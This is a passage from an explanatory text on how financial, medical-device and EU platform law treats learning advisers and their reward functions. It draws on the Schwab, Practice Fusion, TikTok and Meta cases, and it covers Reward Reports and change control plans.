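Users who can't easily leave a service depend more on the law. For an adviser that learns, the main questions are whether the law limits what the program may maximise, whether the program may keep learning once people rely on it, and who must measure the true outcome. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant rules for human advisers or fixed software, so applying them to reinforcement learning takes some interpretation.

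### The client's best interest

In the United States, an investment adviser is a *fiduciary* and must put the client's interests ahead of their own. Wayne Wang, a legal scholar at Berkeley, summarises the rules in *Regulating Algorithmic Accountability in Financial Advising* (CLS Blue Sky Blog). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, divides this duty into two parts. The *duty of care* requires advice in the client's best interest and monitoring for as long as the relationship calls for it. The *duty of loyalty* requires the adviser to deal with any conflict of interest that might bias the advice. Broker-dealers, who mainly buy and sell for customers, have a similar obligation under the 2019 rule Regulation Best Interest, but it applies at the time of each recommendation.

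Older *suitability* rules are less strict and require only reasonable grounds to think that a recommendation fits the customer's finances, goals and tolerance for risk. A robo-adviser that badly misestimates a client's risk aversion $\lambda$ could therefore break the law as well as optimise the wrong reward. But many funds may suit the same client, and a suitability rule alone doesn't stop a broker from picking the one that pays the broker most.

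None of these rules prescribes a reward function or forbids one that includes the firm's revenue. An adviser with that conflict can usually satisfy the duty of loyalty by disclosing it fully and fairly and getting the client's informed consent. The duty of care still applies after she consents, so the advice has to be in her best interest.

A robo-adviser is also allowed to keep learning, since no US authority approves investment algorithms before firms use them. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff suggested that robo-advisers test their code before using it and monitor how it performs afterwards. The firm does this monitoring itself and has no general duty to publish how clients fared compared with what they would have earned under different advice.

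### How Schwab set the cash

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser, charged no advisory fee and kept part of each client's money in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's disclosures from March 2015 to November 2018 said that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions clients would earn less at the same level of risk because of the cash. The SEC's head of enforcement said that Schwab actually based the amount on how much money it wanted to make.

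Schwab made that money by moving the cash to its own bank, lending it out, and keeping the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Suppose $6,000 of a client's $50,000 is in cash, and the bank earns 2.2% on that cash and pays her 0.2%. (All these figures are invented.) Schwab keeps $120 a year. If the $6,000 would have earned 4% in the rest of the portfolio, she gives up $228 a year. If Schwab had invested the cash there and charged an open fee of 0.24% on the whole account, it would have made the same $120 and she would have been $108 better off.

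Three Schwab subsidiaries settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. JD Supra's *SEC Charges Schwab for Misleading* breaks the payment down into $45.9 million of profits to hand back, $5.6 million of interest and a $135 million penalty. The SEC rounds the $186.5 million total up to $187 million and said the money would go to harmed clients. In *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC*, the company pointed out that the SEC's order acknowledged Schwab had addressed these matters years before.

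People at Schwab chose this objective, so an objective can be wrong even when no learning algorithm is involved. The SEC charged Schwab with misleading clients about the cash in their portfolios, not with holding too much of it, so a candid description of the same portfolios might have avoided the case. Clients also sued over the portfolios themselves, alleging a breach of fiduciary duty, but a federal judge dismissed their class action six days before the SEC announced its settlement, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading 'No Hidden Fee' Ads* (2022).

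### A rule that would have removed conflicts

In July 2023, the SEC proposed to require more than disclosure from firms that use predictive technology with investors. A firm would have had to identify every conflict of interest in that technology and eliminate it or neutralise its effect. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to stop firms from using such tools to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor.

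The proposal would have applied directly to the design of a reward. Suppose a robo-adviser learns from

$$R=\text{client's return}+w\times\text{firm's revenue}$$

With the figures above, each dollar moved into cash costs the client 3.8 cents a year and earns the firm 2 cents, so the program would move money into cash whenever $w$ is above 1.9. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to look for this effect and then remove the revenue term or cancel its influence. Under current law, a weight of 1.9 should fail the duty of care, but a small weight that only decides between equally good funds could be lawful if the firm discloses it.

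The SEC gave two main reasons for the stricter rule. An algorithm can repeat the same biased advice to very many people, and personalised output can exploit an individual's biases in ways that are hard to notice.

Wang opposed the proposal, arguing that its definition of the technology was so broad that it would have covered a spreadsheet containing a table of correlations. He also argues that the conflicts are old, since brokers recommended products for the commission long before they had algorithms, and that existing law already deals with them. He cites an Investment Company Institute estimate that compliance would cost $30 billion over ten years, three times the SEC's figure. The institute represents fund companies, so it has an interest in a high number.

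Wang's best evidence comes from an Oregon university pension plan. When the plan had no default investment, brokers' recommendations often left members better off, even though fees had influenced the advice. A rule that drives out conflicted advice can therefore do harm if the alternative is no advice.

The point about spreadsheets is a good reason to narrow the definition. The claim that algorithms create no new conflicts is less convincing, because disclosure only works if the firm knows what to disclose. Schwab's internal analyses showed the effect of holding the cash. A program that learned from the reward above could arrive at the same portfolio without anyone at the firm planning it, and a client who read that the program "considers firm revenue" would have little idea how much that cost her.

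The SEC never adopted the rule, and the older duties still apply. It withdrew the proposal, along with other pending ones, as of 17 June 2025, and said that any future action in this area would start with a new proposal (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025).

### The UK's Consumer Duty

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers under its Consumer Duty, which has been in force since July 2023 for products on sale. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. According to the FCA's guidance, a firm may fail to act in good faith if, for example, it uses an algorithm that produces systematically worse outcomes for some groups of customers without an objective justification.

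Under the Duty, a firm must monitor the outcomes its customers get, including differences between groups, and its board must review the results at least once a year. The Duty doesn't guarantee that investments will go up or specify which number a firm should maximise. A robo-adviser can therefore learn from a proxy, but the firm must also find out how its customers are doing. The firm chooses the measures itself, and if it picks one that makes its results look good, it could be slow to discover a problem.

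The FCA has applied the Duty to a practice much like Schwab's. In December 2023, it wrote to investment platforms and pension operators after a survey of 42 firms. Most of them kept some of the interest on customers' cash, and many also charged a fee on that cash. The FCA told firms to stop doing both, and to make sure that any interest they kept gave customers fair value. Because it didn't have to show that anyone had been misled, the FCA came closer to regulating the objective than the SEC did in the Schwab case, where the charge depended on what the company had said.

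### When medical advice counts as a device

In US law, software intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease can be a medical *device*, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

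1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and doesn't replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

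Software that gives a single answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes this as a softer stance within the same overall approach. The FDA's examples show how small a change can bring the rules back:

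| FDA won't enforce the device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart problems | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests an antibiotic from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates mortality 90 days after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements |

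The sepsis programs described earlier would probably count as devices. They advise on urgent treatment, and the FDA considers a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. A program that doses insulin from continuous glucose readings would fail the first criterion.

Software that advises patients directly, as Oralytics does, doesn't qualify for the exemption. The FDA says such software meets the definition of a device, but it has a more lenient policy for low-risk wellness products. An app that encourages brushing might fall under that policy, while one that claims to treat gum disease probably wouldn't.

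None of the four criteria concerns what the software maximises. For the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. This explanation could expose a bad proxy. A doctor who reads that a risk score predicts the cost of care might ask why a hospital is using it to find the sickest patients. But the developer has to describe the label clearly enough, and the doctor has to notice the problem.

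### Updates that the regulator approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A program that updates weekly might need 52 submissions a year. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. If a later change follows the plan, it needs no new submission.

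In its final guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, explain how they will develop, test and introduce those changes, and assess the benefits and risks. The December 2024 version explicitly covers updates that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August 2025 version, the manufacturer has to carry out each change exactly as authorised.

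Healthcare Dive adds that the planned changes should be specific and testable. The manufacturer should say whether updates are automatic and whether they'll differ between hospitals or patients. Labels should warn users that the device's performance may change.

Suppose a manufacturer wants a dosing adviser to relearn its policy every month. The manufacturer's plan might let the adviser change how it weighs blood pressure and kidney function, but not which drugs it can recommend. Before each update, the adviser could use held-out records to estimate patients' survival rate under the new policy, and it would switch only if the lower confidence bound was at least as high as the estimate for the old policy. This test, which the regulator would approve beforehand, resembles the safeguard in conservative bandits.

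Such a plan is easier to write for updates than for exploration, which affects patients even in weeks when the policy doesn't change. The manufacturer would have to justify exploration separately. A change to the reward would also be hard to fit into a plan. Switching from rewarding survival to rewarding shorter hospital stays would change the device's goal, and a test written for the first goal wouldn't show whether pursuing the second is safe.

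The manufacturer measures the outcome, and the FDA reviews the plan for measuring it. This is a stronger check than US financial regulation provides. But if the test uses a proxy, a program can pass it at every update while patients' true outcomes get worse.

### An alert that a drug maker paid for

Software that the device rules don't cover can still break other laws. Practice Fusion was a US company whose electronic health records software showed doctors alerts while they were seeing patients. In January 2020, the Department of Justice announced that the company would pay $145 million, including about $26 million in a criminal fine and forfeiture, to settle criminal and civil investigations. This was the first criminal case against a health records vendor.

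According to the Department of Justice, drug companies paid Practice Fusion to create alerts that would increase sales of their products. Practice Fusion asked one opioid maker for nearly $1 million. The civil settlement covered 13 arrangements with drug companies. Some sponsors helped choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the conditions that would trigger it, or drafted its wording. The Department also alleged that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards.

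The opioid maker was Purdue Pharma, which pleaded guilty in November 2020 to federal charges including conspiracy to pay Practice Fusion illegal kickbacks. Bloomberg reported that the pain alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019. That figure doesn't measure how many prescriptions the alerts changed.

In reinforcement-learning terms, the action was whether to show an alert, the state was the patient's record, and the sponsor wanted a policy that raised its sales. As at Schwab, people wrote the rules by hand. But the pain alert was harder to detect because it looked like ordinary clinical guidance and the doctor didn't know who had paid for it.

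The main law in this case was the Anti-Kickback Statute, which forbids paying someone to recommend products that federal health programmes will pay for. It restricts the payment, not the adviser's objective. If a records company rewarded a program for keeping drug makers as advertisers, the program might learn to promote their drugs even if the companies never agreed on a particular alert. Prosecutors might find it much harder to prove a crime, because kickback cases depend on what people intended.

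### What EU law asks of a feed

For platforms, the most detailed law is the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. All but the smallest platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and explain why some count more than others.

This gives users a rough description of the ranking, but not necessarily of the objective. A platform that ranks by a weighted sum could truthfully say that it considers likes, replies and reports. It wouldn't have to publish the weights, and its list of factors might not show that staff had tuned those weights to maximise time on the site.

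For each recommender system, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option that doesn't use *profiling*, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. The option might be a chronological feed or a list of what is popular nearby. It doesn't have to be the default, and it can still maximise engagement, for example by showing the most popular videos.

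How a platform presents the option also matters. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. When people who had chosen a feed without profiling reopened the app, it showed them the profiled one again. The court ordered Meta to respect their choice, and Meta said it would appeal.

The same large platforms must assess the *systemic risks* of their services at least once a year, and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. These risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. The platforms must consider how their recommender systems contribute to the risks, take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and pay for an annual independent audit.

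The DSA doesn't forbid platforms from maximising watch time, and it lets their recommenders keep learning without prior approval. But platforms have to find out what harm this does and act on it. The European Commission comes closest to specifying a reward in its non-binding 2025 guidelines on protecting minors. These recommend that children's feeds prioritise what children say they want to see over signals inferred from their behaviour.

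### The 2026 findings on addictive design

In 2026, the European Commission began to use the risk provisions against the design of feeds. In February, it criticised TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommender, and said in a preliminary finding that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm users' well-being (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

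According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission thinks TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service, for example by adapting its recommender, disabling endless scrolling over time and introducing effective screen-time breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

Meta received similar preliminary findings in July. *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the Commission accused Meta of disregarding information about how much time teenagers spend on its apps at night, and found that users could easily dismiss the apps' time reminders. Meta disagreed and pointed to its accounts for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. The article also describes a New York University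 and Northeastern University study in which 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find.

The latest finding concerns what the recommender selects. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that on 6 November the European Commission told TikTok to change its "For You" feed. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* attributes the "rabbit hole effect" to the recommender system. The worry is that the feed repeatedly shows young people and vulnerable adults content that can damage their mental health. This could happen without anyone intending harm, because if someone lingers on sad videos, a program rewarded for watch time may learn to show more of them.

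All three findings are preliminary, so the companies can respond before the Commission decides. If it confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Meta, Duffy puts that at more than $12 billion. The Commission has fined one company under the DSA. It fined X in December 2025 over verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not over its ranking.

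The legal standard is still vague because "addictive design" has no precise definition, as Isola (2026) notes in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*. She argues that the term describes a whole service built to maximise engagement, not any single feature. On that view, removing endless scrolling would leave much of the problem in place, because the recommender would still learn which videos are hardest to stop watching. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, also wants more than quick fixes and calls for binding design rules. Her article draws on research by Amnesty International, which has campaigned against TikTok's feed.

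The findings also mainly concern whether the companies assessed and reduced risks, not how much the feeds lower users' welfare, which is hard to establish. The seven-week experiment on X found no significant effect on well-being, though it covered a different platform and its averages could hide harm to a vulnerable minority. The DSA deals with this uncertainty by making the platform responsible for investigating. Platforms hold the data and can run the experiments, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. The Act therefore gives approved outside researchers a right to request data.

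### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the reward. For every high-risk system, the developer must keep technical documentation stating what the system is "designed to optimise for". If the system keeps learning, the developer must limit feedback loops in which its biased outputs shape its later inputs. The system can later make a change without a new assessment if the developer specified that change in the original one, much as under the FDA's plans. The developer must also collect data on how the system performs in use.

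These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that need safety certification under other EU laws. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. As adopted in 2024, the Act included many medical devices among those products.

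Many advisers will remain outside these rules. The Act's list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice or ordinary video feeds. For those, the most relevant part of the Act is its ban, in force since February 2025, on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban covers a technique's effect as well as its purpose, so a developer couldn't defend a manipulative adviser merely by saying that the manipulation was unintended. It would still be difficult to prove that a feed manipulates people and that significant harm followed.

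### Reward Reports

Knowing what a system optimises when it goes on the market isn't enough if its effects appear later. Gilbert and colleagues therefore propose *Reward Reports*, documents that describe what a learning system is meant to optimise and that its operator revises while people use it. A companion paper, *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), sets out what they should contain. Besides basic details of the system, a report covers:

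- the goal, the numbers the system optimises and the ways it might fail;
- who is responsible for the system, whom it affects and how they can complain;
- the reward, the data, the algorithm and their known limits;
- how the operator evaluates the system;
- how often the operator will review the report, what would trigger an earlier review, and a log of past changes.

The report also lists *oversight metrics*, which the operator watches but the program doesn't optimise. For an adviser, these could include occasional measurements of true outcomes. If the optimised number goes up while an oversight metric goes down, the operator has a reason to revisit the reward.

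Facebook's 2018 change shows how this might work. A report written that January could have listed the points for comments as the optimised number and users' ratings of their feeds as an oversight metric, with a fall in those ratings triggering a review. When users complained in surveys that summer, the company would have had to review the points or record why it didn't, but the proposal wouldn't have required it to change them.

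There is little evidence that Reward Reports work in practice. The companion paper includes examples for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a film recommender, a game-playing program and a traffic controller. Its authors wrote these but didn't run the systems. No company or regulator seems to have published a Reward Report for a live adviser, and nobody appears to have tested whether writing one improves the system. The DSA's risk assessments, which also require operators to document and review harms, are the nearest thing to a trial. In the TikTok and Meta cases, the Commission complains that the companies did this badly, which suggests that a report needs an outside reader with the power to demand a better one.

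### Fixing the algorithm in advance

Clinical trials do almost the opposite. Researchers *pre-register* a trial by publishing its main outcome and methods before they have results, so they can't later pick whichever outcome looks best. In the Oralytics trial, this meant fixing the reward in advance, along with the learning rule that updated the policy every week.

Suppose the team had noticed in week 20 that participants were ignoring prompts and had doubled the penalty for sending them. Later participants might have done better, but the trial would have tested a mixture of two algorithms. Because the change would have depended on the results so far, the final analysis would also have been harder to trust. A Reward Report would have encouraged the team to make such a change and explain it.

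Pre-registration stops people from adjusting a test until it gives the result they want, while a Reward Report is meant to stop them from optimising a number long after doing so has stopped helping users. A flawed reward can usually be tolerated until the end of a trial that lasts months, provided somebody is watching for harm, but not throughout a service that runs for ten years.

An operator could combine them by freezing the reward for a fixed period, naming in advance a true outcome that the program doesn't optimise, and changing the reward only between periods. For a toothbrushing app, the true outcome might be measured by dental examinations of a random sample of users each year. The FDA's change control plans could accommodate some of this for medical devices. In finance and on platforms, operators would have to adopt these measures voluntarily.
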